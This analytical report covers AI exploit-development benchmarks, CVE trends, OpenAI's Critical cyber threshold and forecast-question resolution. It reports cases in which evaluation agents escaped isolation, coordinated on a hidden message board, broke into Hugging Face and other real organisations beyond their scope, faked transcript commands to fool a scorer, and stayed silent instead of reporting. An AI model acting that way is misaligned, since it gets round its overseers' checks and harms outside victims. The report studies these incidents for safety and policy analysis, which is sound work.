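| Test | What the model started with | Best result for Mythos Preview | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 JavaScript engine | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | 181 working exploits | A way through the sandbox and other defences |
| About 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz | The code, with no known flaw | Full control of what the program runs next, on 10 targets | A way to reach the same code in the finished product |
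| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in V8 | A known flaw and its patch | Running code on 21 of the 41 | A way out of the browser tab |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 157 working exploits | A way past the defences that the standard test turns off |

The OSS-Fuzz test is the only one of the four in which the model had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program executes next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once but no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets and produced a handful of results at levels 3 and 4. Nearly all its other crashes were at levels 1 and 2, so fewer than 2% of its crashes gave full control. Counting only crashes would have made the improvement look much smaller than it was,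 and the danger much greater.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built this benchmark around 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. A program checks each exploit for 16 separate abilities, such as reading memory or redirecting the processor. It also reruns the exploit with memory laid out differently, so that the exploit can't succeed by using an address from an earlier run.

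V8's inner sandbox, which isolates the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects, stayed on. Mythos Preview got past it in more than half of the cases. No other model in Anthropic's comparison reached the top level, which is running code of the attacker's choice in the whole V8 process. One other entry on the public leaderboard reached that level for two flaws, using a private harness. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over an entire browser tab, so the attacker would still have to escape the sandbox around the tab.

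The figure of 21 includes any flaw for which at least one of up to six attempts worked. Lbath and colleagues cite a later comparison by Anthropic on browser-engine flaws, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts. If the tests are comparable and every flaw is equally hard, a 14% chance per attempt would give about 60% over six attempts, a little more than the 51% it achieved in the earlier test. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights released in August 2026, succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts. The two-point gap could easily be chance, so by then the ability was no longer limited to a restricted model.

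A score can depend on how the test defines success. In 226 ExploitGym tasks, Mythos Preview captured the secret that proves an exploit worked, but 69 of those didn't count because it had exploited a different flaw from the one the test intended. A researcher measuring whether the model can use a particular flaw should exclude those 69, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop, measures the severity of exploits by how much money they steal. It uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out automatically. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 of the tested contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The exploit is itself the theft, so the test measures harm directly rather than only whether an attacker can run code.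 Few other kinds of software allow this.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws depends on the model's own severity ratings. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of these ratings, agreed exactly with 89%, and differed by more than one level in only about four cases. Anthropic extrapolated from these results to more than a thousand further critical flaws. The agreement is impressive, but it would mean less if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. It also doesn't show that an attack would work, because the contractors, like the model, judged how severe each flaw looked.

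### What curl's maintainers confirmed

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through a programme for open-source projects, but it never arrived, and someone else ran the scan for him. He described the result in the blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* and mentioned it again in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The report on about 178,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team judged three to be false positives that described documented behaviour, one an ordinary bug and one a low-severity vulnerability.

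Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found flaws better than the earlier tools that had scanned curl, though he said he could speak only about one codebase. He also thinks that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

The scan was a harder test of discovery than it looks, because Mythos Preview was searching for bugs that remained after AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned curl. Those earlier scans had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVEs. According to its method note, the Mythos Preview scan rechecked each candidate by rereading the source, whereas Anthropic's harness normally runs the program and tries to trigger the flaw. A requirement to demonstrate actual harm might have eliminated three of the five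 claims. The scan therefore shows that a strong model can find little new in well-examined code in one attempt, but it is poor evidence of the most the model could find.

A much larger batch arrived on 5 November 2026, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. As far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses. The service rated one claim medium and 44 low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

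| Reports | Claimed or sent | Real problems | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%) |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct only if somebody confirms it as a vulnerability. The two curl batches would therefore score C0, which is too low for any autonomy level. The Firefox batch would also score C0 if Anthropic presented all 112 reports as vulnerabilities. Yet Lbath and colleagues give Mythos Preview their top grade for correctness, partly because independent firms checked 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6%. These results come from different software and possibly different models, but maintainers and hired reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

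Those ideas change over time. Stenberg says that curl has deliberately raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes more of the far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have received CVE numbers a year earlier. An AI system that kept submitting reports of the same quality would appear to get worse as the threshold rose.

Even with the higher bar, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Stenberg wrote in May that every curl vulnerability from the last few years was rated low or medium, and that the most recent high-severity CVE dated from October 2023. A low-rated flaw can still matter because curl has tens of billions of installations, but none of the recent ones would count in a question about "a critical zero-day in widely used software."

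### What changed in the public record in 2026

Firefox and curl are unusually well-run projects. To study software as a whole, Lbath and colleagues compared about ten years of CVE records with data on fixes and attacks. There were 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Monthly totals nearly quadrupled during 2026. The catalogue understates the rise for some projects, such as Mozilla's, which put 316 bugs into three records, but organisations that give every bug its own record push the total up.

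The share of flaws rated Critical or High also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the increase remains when the comparison is limited to the same organisations and types of flaw. Among bugs whose age is known, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

This fits the idea that AI systems are uncovering serious flaws that people had missed, but the records don't establish it. Records that name an AI system as the finder were about as likely to be rated Critical or High as other records from the same organisations. If AI were finding worse bugs than people do, that share should have been higher among the labelled records, though the many unlabelled ones may hide a difference.

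Attackers do not seem to have become faster. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a vulnerability as exploited when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share attacked on or before the day of the record stayed between 24% and 30%. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, slightly later than in the previous six years.

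Anthropic's experiments showed that AI can produce exploits for patched flaws within hours. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping with the extra load, or that attackers may not yet use these systems widely or in ways that show up in the catalogues. The catalogues also omit attacks that nobody noticed. For now, the doubling of vulnerability records is poor evidence that attacks have doubled.

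### OpenAI's Critical threshold, clause by clause

AI companies have to choose a model's safeguards before any harm can appear in the public record. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

There are two ways to reach Critical. In the first, a model with tools can find and build zero-day exploits that meet all the conditions in the table below. In the second, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it receives only a high-level goal. Mythos Preview isn't an OpenAI model, but Anthropic published enough about it to try out the wording of the first:

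| Clause | What it leaves open | What Anthropic reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | Whether an elaborate hacking harness is a tool | A simple harness was enough for FreeBSD |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | How reliably an exploit must work | Exploits for FreeBSD, Linux and several browsers |
| "of all severity levels" | Whether the worst kind alone would do | Remote control of FreeBSD, but only local attacks on Linux |
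| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many, and what makes a system hardened or critical | Exploits in every major operating system and browser, most of them still secret |
| "without human intervention" | When the intervention has to stop | No help after the first request for FreeBSD, some help for the most serious browser attacks |

The "hardened" requirement is the most difficult to apply. The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so Critical presumably requires stronger defences, but neither threshold specifies which. FreeBSD's developers take security seriously, yet the successful attack faced almost none of the usual protections. FreeBSD counts as hardened if the word describes the product, but probably not if it describes the defences the exploit overcame.

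The two browser-engine tests don't meet the clause on a strict reading, because they left out the sandbox around the tab and used flaws that somebody had already found. Mozilla's 271 bugs satisfy "zero-day" and come from a hardened product, but the count includes no functional exploits. Carlini and colleagues say their zero-day exploits worked with all defences enabled, but the Linux ones began from an account on the machine, which a remote attacker would first have to obtain.

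OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes the condition "without human intervention", which rules out some of the strongest evidence. In one browser attack, a web page could let its author write directly to the operating system's kernel, which defeats roughly all the layers of defence an ordinary user has. But Anthropic's staff helped to extend this attack after the model had built the first exploit by itself. The threshold also doesn't specify whether choosing the target or checking the finished exploit counts as intervention, which people also disagreed about in the case of XBOW.

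A lenient reader could therefore have rated Mythos Preview Critical in April 2026. A strict reader would have needed to see several complete attacks on well-defended systems, with no help between the request and the result. Anthropic may have had such attacks among those it was keeping secret until the flaws were fixed.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the level

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In August it had said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach that level. The August statement needs much less evidence, since a company can fail to rule out a level because its tests have become too easy. A classification can also be a precaution, as it was when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to that model's system card.

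To show that Astra meets the first definition, OpenAI would need examples of exploits that work against many well-defended products with every defence on. The makers of those products would have to confirm that they hadn't known about the flaws, and OpenAI would have to explain what its staff did between the request and the exploit. High scores on tests such as ExploitBench can support the case but can't replace these examples, because the tests supply the flaw. A large number of discovered vulnerabilities can't replace them either.

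The classification is OpenAI's judgement of its own model. Lbath and colleagues note that companies assess such thresholds mostly through internal evaluations, and on their scale a company's bare statement about its own system is only E1 evidence. Most outsiders can't repeat the tests on Astra because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

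OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate, because a Critical rating advertises a powerful model, but the rating also obliges the company to add safeguards and restrict a product it wants to sell. For safety, it makes sense to apply the rating before proving every clause of the threshold, because waiting could mean running a dangerous model without enough protection. The rating is therefore good evidence that OpenAI considered the risk serious, but weaker evidence that Astra can do everything the threshold describes.

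The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers hadn't asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope they had set. The result is evidence from outside OpenAI that Astra can complete an attack, but because the targets were simulated, it doesn't establish that the model can build zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems".

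## Intrusions that nobody ordered, 2026: Hugging Face and other real systems

In the UK Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, but the targets were simulated. In July 2026, agents running on two other OpenAI models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, also without being asked.

### The task

On 7 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally stop a model from doing dangerous cyber work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

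Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Each agent had to attack one program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. For an estimated 30–40% of the tasks, however, success was impossible, because nobody could turn the specified vulnerability into a working exploit. (If that estimate is right, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits on ExploitGym amount to about 25–29% of the possible tasks, rather than 17% of all of them.)

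Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages, and about 1,200 ended up sharing a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Agents also got out of their test environment and onto the internet.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated check of their transcripts would reject flags obtained this way. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to fool that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set it up, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

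### Who chose Hugging Face, and why

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. On 9 July the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on the site, which recorded another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. It asked the other agents whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into the company's production systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part in total.

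Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. They had other AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasoning of 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that of 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts. When the classifiers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

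The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their conclusion is still plausible, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal.

The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

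Ethical objections seldom stopped the agents. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), although the agents were already using a sandbox they had broken into. The researchers found that between three and six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, but none did.

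### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", though the company didn't yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

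On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

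OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

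These failures show that an attack can go ahead without human approval simply because people misread the warnings. They don't mean that anyone approved the attack on Hugging Face, which hadn't begun yet.

The agents gained extensive access but, as far as anyone has reported, did limited damage. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmarks. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

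It's unclear how the attack would have developed if it had continued. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know why.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" can mean at least three things in a case like this. Suppose the engineer from the Quillprint example tells her agent to look for flaws in the copy on her test machine, and it works through the night. The agent is autonomous in that it works without step-by-step help. If she had asked for flaws in any label-printing program and the agent had picked Quillprint, it would also have chosen its own target. If she had restricted it to the test machine but it had broken into the server of Quillprint's maker to read old bug reports, it would have acted against her wishes.

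An agent can be autonomous in some of these senses but not others. A criminal might tell an agent to rob any company it can, then let it work unsupervised. That agent works without help and chooses its victim, but it does what its operator wants. Conversely, an agent whose supervisor directs almost every step can still ignore an order to stop.

The Hugging Face intrusion meets all three conditions. People launched the agents and supplied their tasks and budgets, but nobody helped them with the attack, and agents picked the target. The attack went against OpenAI's wishes, since the instructions limited each agent to a single vulnerability and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

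The second condition fits the group better than it fits each of the 700 agents. Of the 100 agents in the motive study, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job. Agents like these followed a plan that others had started. But no human gave the orders, so this doesn't affect whether the intrusion as a whole was autonomous.

Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* had already called GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, autonomous, but the hackers chose the victims and approved the main steps. Claude acted against Anthropic's wishes in that campaign, though not against those of the hackers operating it. The third sense of "autonomous" therefore has to depend on the wishes of whoever gave the agent its task. Otherwise, every criminal use of a commercial model would count as the AI disobeying.

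Lbath and colleagues rate the July attacks A5 at C1, the only A5 rating on their map. A5 requires a system to choose its own targets, and they write that the agents turned to other companies' systems "without human direction" and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities there. But the rating does not depend on disobedience. An agent that chose its own targets on HackerOne with its owner's permission could also be rated A5, so tracking how often AI systems attack against orders requires a separate measure.

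### How good the evidence is

Lbath and colleagues count the case as independently confirmed by Hugging Face and METR, but the two confirmed different things. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, but on 16 July it couldn't have known whether a person had ordered it, because its records would have looked much the same either way. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why, and relied partly on the two companies for the break-in's technical details.

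This is still much better evidence of autonomy than what Anthropic published about GTG-1002, because outsiders read the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. But the researchers agreed on their questions with OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

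There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and admit they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. Its errors probably matter more for conclusions about the agents' motives than for the basic facts, which the companies' own records also support.

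The agents had also altered some of the evidence, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked commands or results. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests. Mayoral-Vilches wants builders to publish complete logs to support their claims of autonomy. After this case, they would also have to show that the agent couldn't edit the logs.

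### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three intrusions by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts the number of affected runs at six, or about one in 23,500.

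The models were playing capture the flag in a fictional scenario. PBS reported that they had been told to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a secret. A mistake in the set-up let them reach the internet, and they broke into real organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Attack one program through one specified vulnerability | Break into a machine in a fictional network |
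| Real target | Hugging Face | Three organisations that Anthropic didn't name |
| Known harm | Access to production systems, logins, private code and five customer datasets | Access to production infrastructure |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months after the earliest case; two of the victims hadn't noticed |
| Acted without step-by-step help? | Yes | Apparently |
| Chose the target? | Yes | Perhaps only by mistake |
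| Acted against the operator's wishes? | Yes, and many agents acknowledged it | Clearly so only if a model continued after learning that the target was real |

A model that mistook a real company for the fictional one was trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic didn't want it to attack that company, but the attack was closer to an accident than to disobedience. Paganini reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype) behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. "Claude hacked three companies" is therefore too crude a summary for judging autonomy, and each case should be judged separately.

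Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. By November, Lbath and colleagues had added Meta to the companies whose models had been involved in similar events. Some happened while the companies were using their own models, and others happened during outside evaluations.

That still isn't enough to estimate how common such intrusions are. The known cases are probably an undercount, since Anthropic looked for its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and most of the victims in them had noticed nothing. The count also depends on what one treats as a single case. The 700 agents at Hugging Face shared discoveries and gave each other work, so their activity is much closer to one intrusion than to 700 independent ones.

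### Did the test supply the intent?

The obvious objection is that these companies shouldn't have been surprised when their models hacked something, because they had told the models to hack and removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be persistent and accidentally gave many agents impossible tasks, which might lead a person to look for a way to cheat too.

I accept much of this as an explanation of why the attack happened when it did. It also makes the number of intrusions during these tests a poor guide to how often a public chatbot would break into a company. Wijk and colleagues think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

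But the objection doesn't show that people supplied the intent to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI gave each agent a reason to exploit one particular program and a rule against other approaches. Switching off a filter removes an obstacle without giving a model a new goal. Neither company had removed the models' safety training, either. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither OpenAI model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with almost any request, and Anthropic says the same of its models.

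The best evidence against the objection comes from two training runs in May that had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI asked one agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break through its network restrictions to get them. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database file and used an accidentally exposed login to search for it on Hugging Face. Both incidents were far less serious than the July attack, but they show that a model can start crossing boundaries in an ordinary task when it gets stuck.

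Those who call these intrusions autonomous can reply that no person selected or approved any of the victims. That reply seems decisive for Hugging Face, because agents identified the company, gave reasons for attacking it and carried on after acknowledging that they had no permission. It is weaker for Anthropic's cases, because people had told the models to break into a machine, and a model may have misunderstood only which machine they meant.

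Whether an attack was autonomous is also a separate question from who is responsible for it. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet in 1988, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a company can be careless without malice, and the missed warnings are much more relevant to whether OpenAI was careless than the agents' choice of target is.

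An experiment could show how much the test contributed to the July attack. Researchers could give the same model ordinary office tasks, make some of them impossible, leave the classifiers on, and count how often it attacked a simulated outside company. They could repeat this with hacking tasks and with the classifiers off. Outsiders can't do this with the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and says even its own researchers no longer have access.

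## How the same events resolve under different forecast questions

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the experiment that would show how much its test contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and forecasters can't wait for it because their questions have deadlines. Several forecast questions about AI hacking were open between 2024 and 2026, and the same bug or break-in can satisfy one but not a similar-sounding one.

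### Who gets the credit for a vulnerability

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. The question *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2027, an AI agent is "credited in a CVE report" with finding a novel vulnerability. The vulnerability must have a CVE number and be in a real, deployed system, so contest software and deliberately vulnerable programs don't count. The AI must have found it through its own analysis rather than just assisting a person. An AI-enhanced fuzzer qualifies if it does "novel reasoning about attack surfaces". Scanners without AI reasoning, tools that look for known patterns and AI coding assistants don't qualify.

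The question's creator initially put the probability at about 55%. The creator thought AI was nearly capable enough, but that it would be hard to get people to credit it as the discoverer rather than treat it as the researcher's tool: "This is really a question about attribution norms more than capability." A trader then asked whether it would count if the official record named a person, but that person said in a blog post that the agent had found the flaw. In February 2026 the creator answered that it would, as long as the agent had demonstrably done the core work of discovery.

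That clarification made the question much easier to resolve Yes. The title requires an agent to "discover and report" a flaw. The criteria drop the reporting requirement but require credit in a CVE report, and the clarification drops the credit requirement too. Anyone who had bet No because CVE records seldom name a tool lost that reason for the bet, even though what AI could do had not changed.

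Even a record that names an AI system may not show which work the system did and which work people did. Lbath and colleagues attribute the finding to an AI system in 268 CVE records from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026, about ten times as many per month. But they include a record if its credit names only the system's operator, or if the flaw appears on a list that an AI company published. The 268 records are therefore only weak evidence of how many flaws AI systems found without help in 2025, though they are good evidence that people were crediting those systems.

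Big Sleep's discovery of CVE-2025-6965 in July 2025 may already have met the market's terms. The criteria set no start date, so an older find can count. The flaw has a CVE number, it was in released versions of SQLite, and Google publicly credited the agent, which is all the attribution the clarified rules require. But attackers already knew of the flaw, so it may not count as "novel". A strict reader could also say that Big Sleep only assisted a human investigation, because Google's analysts gave it a tip.

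Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes three zero-days that fit better. All three have 2025 CVE numbers, and two are in the code-hosting program Soft Serve and one in the JavaScript engine QuickJS. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, came across them while trying out models on realistic software, though it's not clear how much its staff did to confirm them.

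The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic described in April 2026 is the best candidate. It has a CVE number, and Anthropic says nobody took part after the initial request. But Mythos Preview did the work through Claude Code, which many people would call an AI coding assistant, and the market excludes those. The creator presumably meant tools that help a person write code, but a literal reading could rule out the FreeBSD flaw.

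So AI systems had probably met the clarified criteria before 19 April 2026, when traders put the chance at 90%. The missing 10% is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a trader who buys at 90% gains at most 11% and may have to wait until January 2027 for it, and the creator could still read "autonomously" strictly.

### When the label is enough

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people forecast whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Their final combined forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

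The question could resolve Yes only if an attack made substantial use of AI, was credibly attributed to a state or a group with state ties, and caused measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. The AI did not have to act autonomously. AI-written phishing emails could meet the first condition, as could a credible report that simply called the attack "AI-enabled" or "AI-assisted". According to the question's background section, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work autonomously in GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, but the accuracy of that figure did not affect how the question would resolve.

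GTG-1002 meets the first condition because Anthropic called the campaign "AI-orchestrated", one of the labels on RAND's list. It probably meets the second, if Anthropic's threat intelligence team counts as "a major technology company's security division". The campaign took place before the question opened, but the criteria have no start date. It fails the third condition: "Purely espionage operations that do not disrupt operations will not count."

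RAND needed that exclusion because the criteria list financial losses above $1 million as an example of disruption, and a bank could easily spend that much cleaning up after spies. Without it, people could have argued over whether the cost of an investigation counts as a loss.

If RAND had replaced "AI-enabled" with "fully autonomous", the question would still have resolved No, and the 4% forecast would probably have fallen only a little. A low forecast on a question like this shouldn't reassure anyone about autonomous attacks in general. Lbath and colleagues cite a security firm's September 2026 report on AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target. Even if that campaign had happened before the deadline, it would have met RAND's criteria only if somebody had linked it to a state and it had disrupted infrastructure.

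### Breaches that nobody intended

Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* comes much closer to the intrusions of 2026. The question is based on work by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and runs until the end of 2045. Traders put it at 61% in December 2025, before any of those intrusions. To resolve Yes, one publicly documented case has to satisfy all of these conditions:

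- A deployed AI system, on its own initiative, gets into a high-risk system or gives somebody else access to one.
- The people using it didn't explicitly tell it to break into that system.
- A government body or international organisation has reported on the case, or major news coverage has relayed its findings.
- Such a body, or news coverage citing it, calls the case a serious or major security breach.

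The Hugging Face attack meets the intent condition. The criteria allow broad instructions but exclude direct ones such as "steal these secrets". OpenAI had told each agent to attack one program unrelated to Hugging Face.

It is harder to decide whether the agents were "deployed", which the criteria explain as "used in the real world, not just a lab demo". Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and all of them were taking part in a test. A company's internal test could count as a lab demo, but breaking into another company's servers could count as real-world use. The exclusion for tests doesn't settle the question, because it covers only tests on fake or fully simulated systems, and Hugging Face's systems were real.

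It's also doubtful that Hugging Face was "high-risk". The examples in the criteria are controls for power grids and other infrastructure, private stores of severe exploits, and files for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The benchmark datasets that the agents reached might come close to the second example if they contained working exploits against important software.

The conditions on official bodies are the most likely to keep the answer at No. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR know the most about the attack, but none of them is a government body. Lbath and colleagues rate the attack as fully autonomous, and several of them work at a US government institute, but their paper is a preprint, not a government report. They also cite an August 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. But that report concerns agents in the Institute's own tests,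 and the Institute describes their behaviour in the title as "unsanctioned", which is milder than a serious breach.

A page on an official website can also look more authoritative than it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers nine zero-days that OpenAI models identified in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. The summary is AI-generated, and according to a warning on the page, the monitor's information should not be reported as the OECD's official view. A similar entry about Hugging Face should not be enough to resolve a question as Yes, though a hurried judge might accept it.

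In Anthropic's three intrusions, nobody had told the models to attack real companies. But they were told to break into a fictional one, which is much closer to "hack this system" than anything OpenAI had said about Hugging Face.

Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026*, which stood at 21% in April, treats intent differently. It covers damage to a company worth more than $10 billion by an agent that the company's insiders launched without meaning to harm the company. The damage to Hugging Face can't count, because OpenAI's staff launched the agents. The agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's internal services could count if it did serious enough damage to OpenAI.

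### Harnesses, retries and human insight

Some questions have useful rules on how much help an AI may receive. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025* is about Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests. The rules permit any harness that gives the AI no systematic unfair advantage over the people who did the same tasks. The AI may have up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams can usually submit more than one answer. If the attempts are independent, a system that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The AI's computing power may not cost more than a person's wages for the same work. If a model has seen the answers in training, the judges can adjust or disqualify its score.

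The wage rule is a sensible way to exclude brute force, and it could also apply to discoveries in real software. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a little under $20,000. At an expert wage of $100 an hour, that search would satisfy the rule only if an expert would have needed at least about 200 hours to get the same results.

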